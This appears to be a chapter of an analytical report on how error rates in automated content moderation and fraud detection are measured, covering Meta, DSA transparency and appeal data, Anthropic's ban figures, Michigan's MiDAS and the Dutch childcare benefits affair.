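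These figures measure decisions about content, so they don't show how often Meta bans accounts by mistake. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that the company first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its network security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts. A random sample of removed posts would miss this error, and a sample of suspended accounts would give it the same weight as the mistaken suspension of an account with ten followers.

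### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would hand more enforcement to advanced AI systems. According to Meta (2026), in early tests these systems found twice as much content soliciting sex from adults as its review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to compare each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploy it only if it consistently outperforms current methods. By June, large language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, according to a Financial Times report that Wallace cites. Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year.

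In July, a Meta spokesman said that the company's new AI tools made 13% fewer mistakes than staff and caught 10% more violations (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). If both figures are right, Meta has improved detection rather than just changed its threshold for removal, because both kinds of error fell. Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts, ten of them wrongly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would remove 8.7 harmless posts and 99 harmful ones from the same material, and the share of removals that are correct would rise from 90% to 92%.

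But the claim doesn't include the original error rate. A 13% reduction could mean a drop from 10% to 8.7% or from 20% to 17.4%. "Mistakes" might also include violations that the system left up. Even if the AI makes fewer mistakes per decision, the total can rise if it makes more decisions. Twice as many decisions at a 13% lower error rate would produce 74% more mistakes.

Meta later described the result as an average from its latest tests, in a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026). An average can hide groups for whom the AI does worse than staff. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often took down posts they shouldn't. These employees see problems that an average hides, but their reports don't show how common the problems are.

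Measured error rates also depend on who decides what counts as a mistake. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta's moderation models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. They can therefore learn the reviewers' misunderstandings, and models trained the same way to judge their decisions may miss the resulting errors. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models enforce the rules and check the results, the statistics will omit violations that both overlook.

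Meta's global precision offers a rough check on the claim. Between the third quarter of 2025 and mid-2026, it stayed at just over 90% on Facebook and rose from over 87% to about 92% on Instagram. This is evidence against a general collapse in accuracy during the move to AI, but only weak evidence that AI caused the improvement on Instagram, since Meta also changed other parts of its enforcement. Publishing the test results by language and type of violation would allow a better check. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, asked for the test results in March (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

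### What the EU's new reports show

The DSA also requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The first reports in a common format appeared in early 2026 and covered July to December 2025. They give *accuracy* (the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly), precision and *recall* (another name for the detection rate).

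Most of the figures look excellent, but the platforms seem to have measured them on very different material. With accuracy *A*, precision *P*, recall *R* and a share *b* of violations among the cases tested, misses make up *b*(1 − *R*) of all cases and wrongful flags make up *bR*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together they must equal 1 − *A*, so

$$b=\frac{1-A}{(1-R)+R(1-P)/P}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. The results are approximate because some platforms rounded their numbers.

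| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |

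If 96% of TikTok's test cases were violations, a system that flagged everything would have a precision of 96%. TikTok's reported precision of 97.6% would then be weak evidence of how the system treats ordinary videos, most of which are harmless. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy cannot all describe the same set of cases, because its precision and recall mean that at most 11% of decisions could be wrong, but its accuracy implies 16%. Averaging each figure separately across countries could produce such a mismatch.

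YouTube's figures are the strangest, probably because it counted misses in an unusual way or made a reporting error. If its software caught only 0.15% of violations, a system that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. YouTube also reported taking about 30 million actions on user content on its own initiative in those six months. If software made all of those decisions with the stated precision and recall, users must have posted about 17 billion violations in the EU.

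Facebook's figures are easier to believe. It reported that its automated moderation in the EU missed nearly half of violations and that about 4% of the automated flags were wrong. Meta's worldwide figure for roughly the same period, which covers enforcement by both software and people, allowed for nearly 10% of Facebook removals being wrong. The two error rates are compatible because they cover different sets of decisions.

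The European Commission hoped the new format would let people check the reports against the database of individual decisions. Its notice, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), says the two now use matching categories. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison and found substantial inconsistencies at all eight platforms. Facebook's two counts of actions it took on its own initiative under its terms of service differed by only 7%. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions on user content, but the database contained 0.17 million. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million, compared with 0.15 million in the database.

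The records also don't reliably show which decisions software made, so nobody can use them to calculate the error rate of automated decisions. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports, but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions there as manual, although it supposedly made them on the same day users created the posts.

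### A natural experiment from 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's human reviewers at home, and the company let software remove more videos without the usual human check. YouTube later said it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, accepting lower accuracy to catch more harmful videos. Its 2020 transparency reports give approximate figures for the quarters before and after the change, which offer a way to study automation without access to individual posts.

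| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Removals nearly doubled from the first quarter to the second, while reinstatements almost quadrupled. If 6.1 million of the second-quarter removals were reversed at the first-quarter rate, about 2.3% of the additional removals were reversed, more than three times that rate. A stricter threshold would be expected to have this effect, since the extra cases it catches are less certain.

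Users appealed only about 3% of removals, so the reinstatements don't measure how many removals were wrong. YouTube also usually withheld strikes (formal warnings that can lead to the loss of a channel) when no person had reviewed the video, which gave uploaders less reason to appeal. Fewer appeals would make the experiment understate the increase in mistakes. But lockdowns changed what people uploaded and watched, so automation may not account for the whole difference. The software of 2020 was also much less capable than the language models that platforms use now, so the experiment is better evidence about removing human checks than about the accuracy of current AI. YouTube brought back more human reviewers later in 2020.

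### When the cause is a fault

YouTube made additional mistakes because of a choice that also let it catch more harmful videos. The Discord bug described earlier had no such benefit. It caused bans where there should only have been a temporary pause on uploads.

The bans over pictures of chessboards and Minecraft inventories that made the news were a small part of Discord's mistaken bans. In GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, Discord's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, says the company banned about 200 users over grid-like images in one weekend, and had banned about 8,000 more since May over other harmless images. The publicised cases were therefore about 2% of the total, and the rest had accumulated over roughly two months.

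Re-reviewing a random sample of bans could have exposed the problem much sooner. If one ban in 20 was wrong and Discord had re-examined 20 randomly chosen bans a day, the chance of finding no mistakes in the first week would have been less than 0.1%. Discord said that a member of staff always reviews flagged content before the company acts, so an even simpler check, searching for bans without a recorded staff decision, should have found the bug without anyone looking at a picture.

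Discord's count of 8,000 mistaken bans does not give an error rate, because we don't know how many accounts the same system banned correctly. The mistakes could have been most of its bans or a small fraction.

In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period. Such an episode may barely show up in a quarterly average. If mistakes doubled for two days, the quarter's total would rise by only about 2%, but at the previous quarter's rate that would mean more than a million additional wrongful removals.

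### The opposite complaint

Many people complain that platforms leave too much up. In 2025, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not act until the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. After a first review, Meta removed only a different post that insulted her. After a second review, it identified the threats and permanently disabled the account.

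The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld Meta's ban of an account but criticised the company for exposing a journalist to danger for so long. The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case, largely from people who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. The comments do not measure how common wrongful bans are, because people with a grievance are more likely to write in, but they show why Meta can face credible complaints about wrongful bans and about slow action against dangerous accounts at the same time.

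Platforms can remove too many harmless posts and also leave too many violations up, because a weak detector can make both errors often. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. A detector catches 520 of them, about the share that Facebook reported for its automated moderation in the EU, and also removes 520 harmless posts. Half of its removals are wrong, and nearly half of the violations stay up. Moving the detector's threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

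Measuring both errors requires a second random sample, drawn from the posts the platform left up. Violations are rare among those posts, so this sample has to be much larger. If one in 2,000 of them breaks the rules, a sample of 1,000 has about a 60% chance of containing no violations.

Meta's prevalence estimates measure how much of what people view breaks its rules, not the share of violations the company catches. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Without knowing what share of nudity removals were correct over the same months, it is hard to tell whether the models recognised nudity better or just removed borderline pictures more readily.

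## What appeal records show and what appeals repair

Few companies publish re-reviews of randomly chosen decisions, but many publish the outcomes of user appeals, especially in the European Union. The *overturn rate* is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. It is easy to misread because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those the system penalised.

### The path of an appeal in the EU

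Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must also tell the user how to contest the decision, as Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

Article 20 lets the user complain to the platform itself, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so some successful complaints correct a false negative rather than a wrongful action.

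A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an outside dispute body under Article 21. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that eleven certified bodies were operating by September 2026. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Their decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith, and users can still sue in court. Lawmakers made the decisions non-binding because critics feared that binding ones would in effect privatise the courts.

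These rights are of little use to people who can't find the form. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promises to simplify reporting and complaints binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to comply. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, where they previously needed 11 to 20. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and says they leave problems such as unjustified account bans unsolved.

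### How often platforms reverse their own decisions

In the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1%) of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Google did not disclose the outcomes of another 17.8 million complaints about Google Search.

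The 30% and 39% totals may cover different services and count partial reversals differently, so the difference between them does not show that platforms became less accurate. Rates for individual services vary far more than these totals do.

| Service | Complaints, July–December 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
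| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

The share of appeals that succeed does not measure how often a platform's removals are wrong. SHEIN's high rate may include products that it was right to remove and restored after the merchant corrected the listing or sent a missing document. YouTube's low rate could mean that it makes few mistakes, that many of its users file hopeless complaints, or that its reviewers seldom recognise a mistake.

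### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a share *e* of all penalties are wrongful. Let $a_w$ be the share of wrongly penalised users who appeal and $a_r$ the share of rightly penalised users who do. If reviewers always reach the right answer,

$$\text{overturn rate} = \frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}$$

The table applies this to three imaginary platforms.

| | Wrongful penalties | Wrongly penalised users who appeal | Rightly penalised users who appeal | Overturn rate |
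|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| Platform B | 10% | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| Platform C | 2% | 50% | 1% | 51% |

A and B make the same proportion of mistakes, but A's overturn rate is almost three times as high because fewer of its rule-breakers appeal. C is the most accurate of the three and has the highest overturn rate.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If A's reviewers recognised only half of the valid appeals, its overturn rate would fall from 40% to 20%. Because a platform can lower its overturn rate by reviewing appeals badly, regulators have good reason not to reward a low rate.

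A change within one service over a short time is more informative, because the same kinds of people are probably appealing. When YouTube switched to automated removals in 2020, the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50% in one quarter, which fits the other signs that the software was making more mistakes.

### Anthropic's bans

The AI company Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The reversals suggest that at least 0.12% of the bans were mistakes. If the 3.3% overturn rate among appeals applied to every ban, about 47,000 bans would be mistakes, nearly 28 times the number reversed.

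The 0.12% includes only people who appealed and won. It leaves out people who were wrongly banned but gave up, and those whose appeals reviewers wrongly rejected. Even treating it as a minimum assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake, although reviewers may sometimes have given a rule-breaker a second chance.

The estimate of 47,000 is based on the assumption that people who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did. It is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But it could also be too low if the reviewers rejected many valid appeals, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

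Both calculations also combine very different kinds of bans. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company bans accounts for repeatedly breaking its usage policy, breaching its terms of service or signing up from an unsupported location. Someone who creates thousands of accounts with a script is unlikely to appeal each ban. If such accounts made up 90% of the total, the 1,700 reversals would be 1.2% of the remaining bans, ten times the headline figure.

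The table sets these numbers beside those in Anthropic's February 2025, August 2025 and July 2026 updates.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
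| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The same two calculations now give 42,000 and 1.2 million mistakes. People appealed about 3.5% of bans, almost the same share as before, so a surge of appeals does not explain why the overturn rate tripled. The most likely explanation is that a larger share of the bans were wrong, but more lenient or more careful reviewers would produce the same pattern. Anthropic published the totals without explaining the change or breaking them down by type of ban.

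### What an outside body found

The best-documented of the outside bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that a one-time grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board paid for its launch, and that the fees platforms pay for each case now fund it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* counts more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit. The centre was able to look at the disputed material in 2,907 cases.

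| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Post left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Account suspended | Under 150 | 35% |
| All | 2,907 | 59% |

About three-quarters of the reviewed cases concerned posts that a platform had left up, so the 59% mainly concerns false negatives. Three organisations that campaign against or monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of these cases, presumably choosing posts they thought clearly broke the rules. The relevant figure for wrongful removals is 52%. It varied by rule, from 65% for restricted goods to 48% for nudity and 45% for hate speech. These rates cover only disputes that users were persistent enough to take to an outside body.

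In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the material within 30 days and the centre ruled for the user by default. Most of these disputes were about suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension cases on Facebook and Instagram. The centre reports that platforms sometimes said they could not find the content and sometimes sent only the short bio from the user's profile. The request itself may be part of the problem, because the centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension, and a platform that suspended someone for suspicious behaviour may have no such post.

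Maynard found that outside bodies decided 85.5% of 7,770 disputes against the platform in the second half of 2025, and wondered whether only strong cases got that far or whether platforms reviewed their own decisions too leniently. Much of that 85.5% probably comes from default decisions, which the bodies make when the platform doesn't supply the files. Appeals Centre Europe's overturn rate rises from 59% to 88% if it counts its defaults as overturned decisions. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings. But in disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to supply the material, it made 66% of its decisions without the full information, nearly always in the user's favour.

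Some of the people with the most at stake cannot use the Dublin centre. Its remit excludes hacked accounts, impersonation and child sexual abuse material, so if software wrongly flags a user's post as abuse material, the user has to seek a review elsewhere.

Users who win a dispute often see no change. According to Eder and colleagues, the final status of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of cases on Meta's platforms. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and under 7% of Meta cases. Eder and colleagues work for User Rights and for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have an interest in a larger role for dispute bodies. But Appeals Centre Europe describes a similar problem. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the disputes from the three organisations and knew of only a handful that a platform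 had carried out.

The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, produced by outside researchers and published in November 2026, lists information sharing, fees and implementation among five problem areas. The dispute settlement bodies received about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves, so at their current size they would repair few mistakes even if platforms obeyed every ruling.

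### Account bans and the dispute over AI reviewing AI

The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision on the account that threatened a journalist was its first on a permanent ban. The Board was far more critical of Meta's system for banning accounts than of the ban itself.

Facebook suspends repeat offenders for increasingly long periods before banning them. Instagram's only intermediate penalty, according to the Oversight Board, is a temporary block on live broadcasting. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so many people face no penalty between a warning and a permanent ban. Meta also gave contradictory explanations, stating on one page that a 30-day restriction applied after five strikes and on another that it applied after ten.

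Many people who wrote to the Board said they had found no way to appeal, or could not download their photos and messages. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board concluded that an appeal is ineffective if Meta puts the case through "the same automated process" and expects a different result. Because this was a pilot, the Board issued principles but no formal recommendations. Users still cannot bring account bans to the Board themselves.

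The Board would accept AI in appeals if it takes the user's written explanation into account and borderline cases get priority for human review. It considered human review especially important when a single violation leads to a permanent ban. Article 20 is stricter on paper because it rules out fully automated decisions on any complaint, but it sets no minimum time for human review, which adds very little if an employee approves the software's answer after two seconds.

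AI can answer millions of people at once, and Meta is already handing much of its review work to language models. But as with re-reviews, a similar system may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose software wrongly bans 1,000 people, all of whom appeal. A reviewer that misses 20% of mistakes, independently of the first system, would leave 200 of them banned. If the reviewer instead repeats the first system's mistake in 700 cases and misses 20% of the other 300, 760 people stay banned. A second review helps most when it uses a different method or new information, such as the user's explanation that the picture is a chessboard.

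Public opinion on who should decide is less clear than this debate suggests. One survey experiment, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), covered paid reviewers, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) reports that people saw decisions by expert panels as more legitimate than those by paid reviewers or algorithms. It also cites other studies that found no significant difference in perceived fairness or trust between human and AI moderators. These findings don't show which reviewer is more accurate.

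### What makes an appeal worth having

Letting people appeal may not make them feel fairly treated. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) gave participants in a large online experiment different ways to contest a moderation decision. None made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none made people feel more in control. Many participants used their appeals to question the use of automation or to object that the whole system was inconsistent, which a ruling on a single post could not settle.

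However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and no appeal could succeed. People may value an appeal mainly because it can give them their account back. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an appeal form alone does not reassure people, but it provides little evidence about appeals that work.

*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on real bans, run with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit with more than 29 million members. For four months in 2022, a bot randomly assigned users who appealed a ban to one of two groups. In one group, appeals went straight to the moderators as usual. In the other, users first had to fill in a form about the rule they had broken, the behaviour that led to the ban and what they might do differently.

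| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached moderators | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The appeal form took a median of under five minutes to complete, but 70% of users abandoned it. Moderators had far fewer appeals to read and granted nearly as many as without the form. Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form mainly discouraged insincere and abusive users. As evidence, they report that people whose opening message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to finish the form.

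The result is less reassuring for innocent users. The success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower with the form, with a margin of error of about four points either way. The data are therefore consistent with the form having prevented none of the appeals that would have succeeded, or as many as half of them. Of the 311 people who gave up, about 260 had written nothing that the researchers' software classified as abusive. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that some may have struggled with the English form.

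The moderators also looked for users who had reflected on their behaviour and understood the rules, much as a parole board would, which is different from looking for errors. An innocent person has nothing to regret, and a form with a question about which rule they broke gives them no natural place to say they are innocent.

Telling users why they were banned helps only if they take in the reason. In the pilot for this experiment, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, although the ban message had told them. The researchers then made users copy the reason into the form. Users need to know the accusation to supply the missing fact rather than just protest. In the design workshops of *Contestability for Content Moderation* (2021), participants from communities that had had trouble with moderation also asked for representation, compassion and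 better communication.

Faster appeals reduce the harm a mistake does. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, by which time a post about an election or a concert has lost most of its value. A fast review can even be better than a more accurate slow one. If 1,000 innocent people lose their accounts, a careful review that restores 900 of them after 65 days leaves the group with a total of 95,000 days without access over a year. A quick review that restores only 800, but within two days, leaves about 75,000. If the other 200 then go to the careful review, which restores 180 of them after 65 days, the total falls to about 21,000. Software could reasonably do the quick review if a person handled every case it did not restore.

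A successful appeal should undo the whole penalty. When Appeals Centre Europe found that TikTok had wrongly suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, it recommended that TikTok restore the post and delete the strike, and TikTok did both. The strike would otherwise have brought the user closer to another ban. Access to data can reduce the loss even for people who never win an appeal. Anthropic lets many users banned under its usage policy log in to export their data, which some of Meta's banned users said they could not do. None of these remedies replaces income that a user lost in the meantime.

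### The case against generous appeals

Human review takes a lot of labor. In 2021, volunteers permanently banned over 4.9 million users from Reddit communities. Atreja and colleagues estimate that if 5% of them appealed, moderators would have about 250,000 appeals to read. In their experiment, about 13% of appeals were abusive. This workload is a serious burden for volunteers but a much lighter one for large companies. Having a person spend two minutes on each of the EU's 165 million contested decisions would take 5.5 million hours over two years, or roughly 1,600 full-time employees across all the platforms.

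Appeals also let some offenders back in. Suppose a platform bans 99,000 offenders and 1,000 innocent people, and all of them appeal. Reviewers restore 90% of the innocent people and mistakenly restore 2% of the offenders. The platform then readmits 900 innocent people and 1,980 offenders, so more than two-thirds of the restored accounts belong to offenders. This is the base-rate problem again, because most of the people appealing are offenders. The review is still worthwhile if a wrongful ban is more than 2.2 times as bad as readmitting an offender. That is plausible when the offence is posting rude comments, but much less so when it is threatening to kill journalists.

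Offenders can also learn from the appeal process. One moderator told Atreja and colleagues that if an automated system asked the same questions often enough, people would work out what to answer. Detailed reasons carry a similar risk, since a spammer can use them to work out which trick to change.

The Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. This is evidence of many unfounded complaints, at least by YouTube's standards. But the rule can also produce false positives. A creator whose harmless videos repeatedly trigger the same faulty detector could lose the right to complain about it.

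Charging a fee is another way to discourage weak appeals. Sullivan and colleagues describe a laboratory game in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested outside dispute settlement for content moderation. Dispute settlement made platforms' decisions more accurate when users paid a noticeable fee that they got back if they won, platforms paid only when they lost, and the rulings were binding. The EU system now meets none of these conditions. The Act permits a small fee, but users choose which body hears their case, so bodies that charge lose users to free ones. Hungary's body was the last to charge, at about €10, and its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026.

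Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They write from the perspective of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms on the subject, and platforms would save money if users paid. But their point about incentives is sound. A platform that pays only when it loses saves a fee each time it gets a disputed decision right, whereas one that pays every time saves money only if better decisions lead to fewer disputes. Eder and colleagues expect that to happen, but free appeals also attract people with hopeless cases, whom better decisions would not deter.

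How strongly a fee deters people depends on whether platforms obey. Suppose a user values an account at *V* and pays a fee *f*, refundable on winning. With a probability *p* of winning, appealing is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{f}{f+V}$$

If an account is worth €90 to its user and an appeal costs €10, appealing is worthwhile when the chance of winning is above 10%, so the fee would deter only the weakest cases. If the platform carries out only one in ten favourable rulings, a win is worth only €9 on average, and the threshold rises to 53%. The fee would then deter many people who had been wrongly banned, so a regulator that wanted a fee would first have to get platforms to carry out the rulings.

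## Official findings on fraud detection and frozen money

An appeal reviews one decision, and only if the person penalised complains. Courts, auditors and parliamentary inquiries can reopen thousands of closed cases at once, including those of people who never appealed. They can also demand records that an enforcer would rather not release. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) explains that a Dutch parliamentary inquiry can summon ministers and question them under oath. Much of the best evidence on wrongly stopped payments comes from such bodies, and most of it concerns government benefits.

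Official findings usually come late, after the damage has become visible. A family that receives a letter stopping its payments cannot know that thousands of others have received the same one. The agency that sent the letters could see the pattern but may not be looking for it. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped child benefit payments to thousands of families who were entitled to them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) found that HMRC was counting ineligible claimants and money saved, but had no direct measure of how claimants fared. The total number of child benefit complaints to HMRC did not rise. The auditor began its investigation after press reports, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

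Inquiries examine cases that went badly wrong, so they can show how a system fails but not how often such systems fail. They also cannot recover information that nobody kept in usable form. HMRC, for example, could not tell its auditor how many claimants had received its longest questionnaire or how long it took on average to restore a payment.

### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, the state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. In many cases, the system also decided whether the claimant had committed fraud. MiDAS cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

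MiDAS compared the wages claimants reported with the wages their employers reported. Claimants reported weekly wages, but employers reported quarterly totals, so the agency spread each total evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no wages for the other six. The average is $500 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden $500 in every week of the claim. The method gives false results for people who lose their jobs partway through a quarter, and they make up a large share of unemployment claimants.

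In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described the next step. The system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and treated failure to answer within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. Michigan could then demand the benefits back, add a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collect the debt from wages and tax refunds. Someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions. In 2016, a state audit found that the agency needed to better explain to people why it was accusing them (FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016)).

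The agency then reviewed its own decisions. It started with more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and the Associated Press (2017) reported. It then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The table lists the agency's reasons for the reversals.

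| Reason for reversal | Share of the 6,872 reversals |
|---|---|
| The finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information arrived after the original decision | 7.5% |
| The agency had not overpaid the claimant at all | 5% |
| An administrative court sent the case back | 0.5% |

Since the agency set out to review every case, these figures avoid the main weakness of overturn rates, which cover only people who appeal. But some of the reversed cases may have been real fraud that nobody could prove. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging of wages, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. The 93% is therefore best understood as the share of accusations that the agency could not support.

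The reversal rate was lower for findings in which staff had some role, but the two groups may have differed from the start, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. Nearly half of the findings involving staff were still reversed. An employee who reviews a case using the same averaged wages the computer used is likely to reach the same conclusion.

Repayment took much longer than the re-review. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the people suing the agency could be compensated, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. A court gave final approval on January 29, 2024 (State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)), more than eight years after the agency had stopped letting the computer decide alone. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, counts about 3,000 claimants,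 who were to get back more than the agency had taken from them. The average was roughly $6,700 each before legal costs. The settlement covered only people from whom the state first took money on or after a set date, so others who had been wrongly accused got nothing from it (Michigan Public, 2022).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive a childcare allowance, which they must repay if they turn out not to have been entitled to it. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

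A computer model scored applications by their risk of being wrong, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that one of the model's risk factors had been whether an applicant held Dutch nationality, which the authority called unlawful and discriminatory. The tax office separately admitted that it had singled out 11,000 people for extra scrutiny because they had a second nationality. The parliamentary inquiry of 2024 concluded that the way agencies chose whom to check had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment.

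Checking one group more often can produce results that seem to justify the extra checks. Suppose one application in five contains a small mistake, whatever the parent's nationality. If the office checks 40% of foreign applicants and 10% of Dutch ones, it will find mistakes by 8% of the foreign applicants and 2% of the Dutch. Anyone who looks only at the mistakes found will think that foreign parents are four times as risky.

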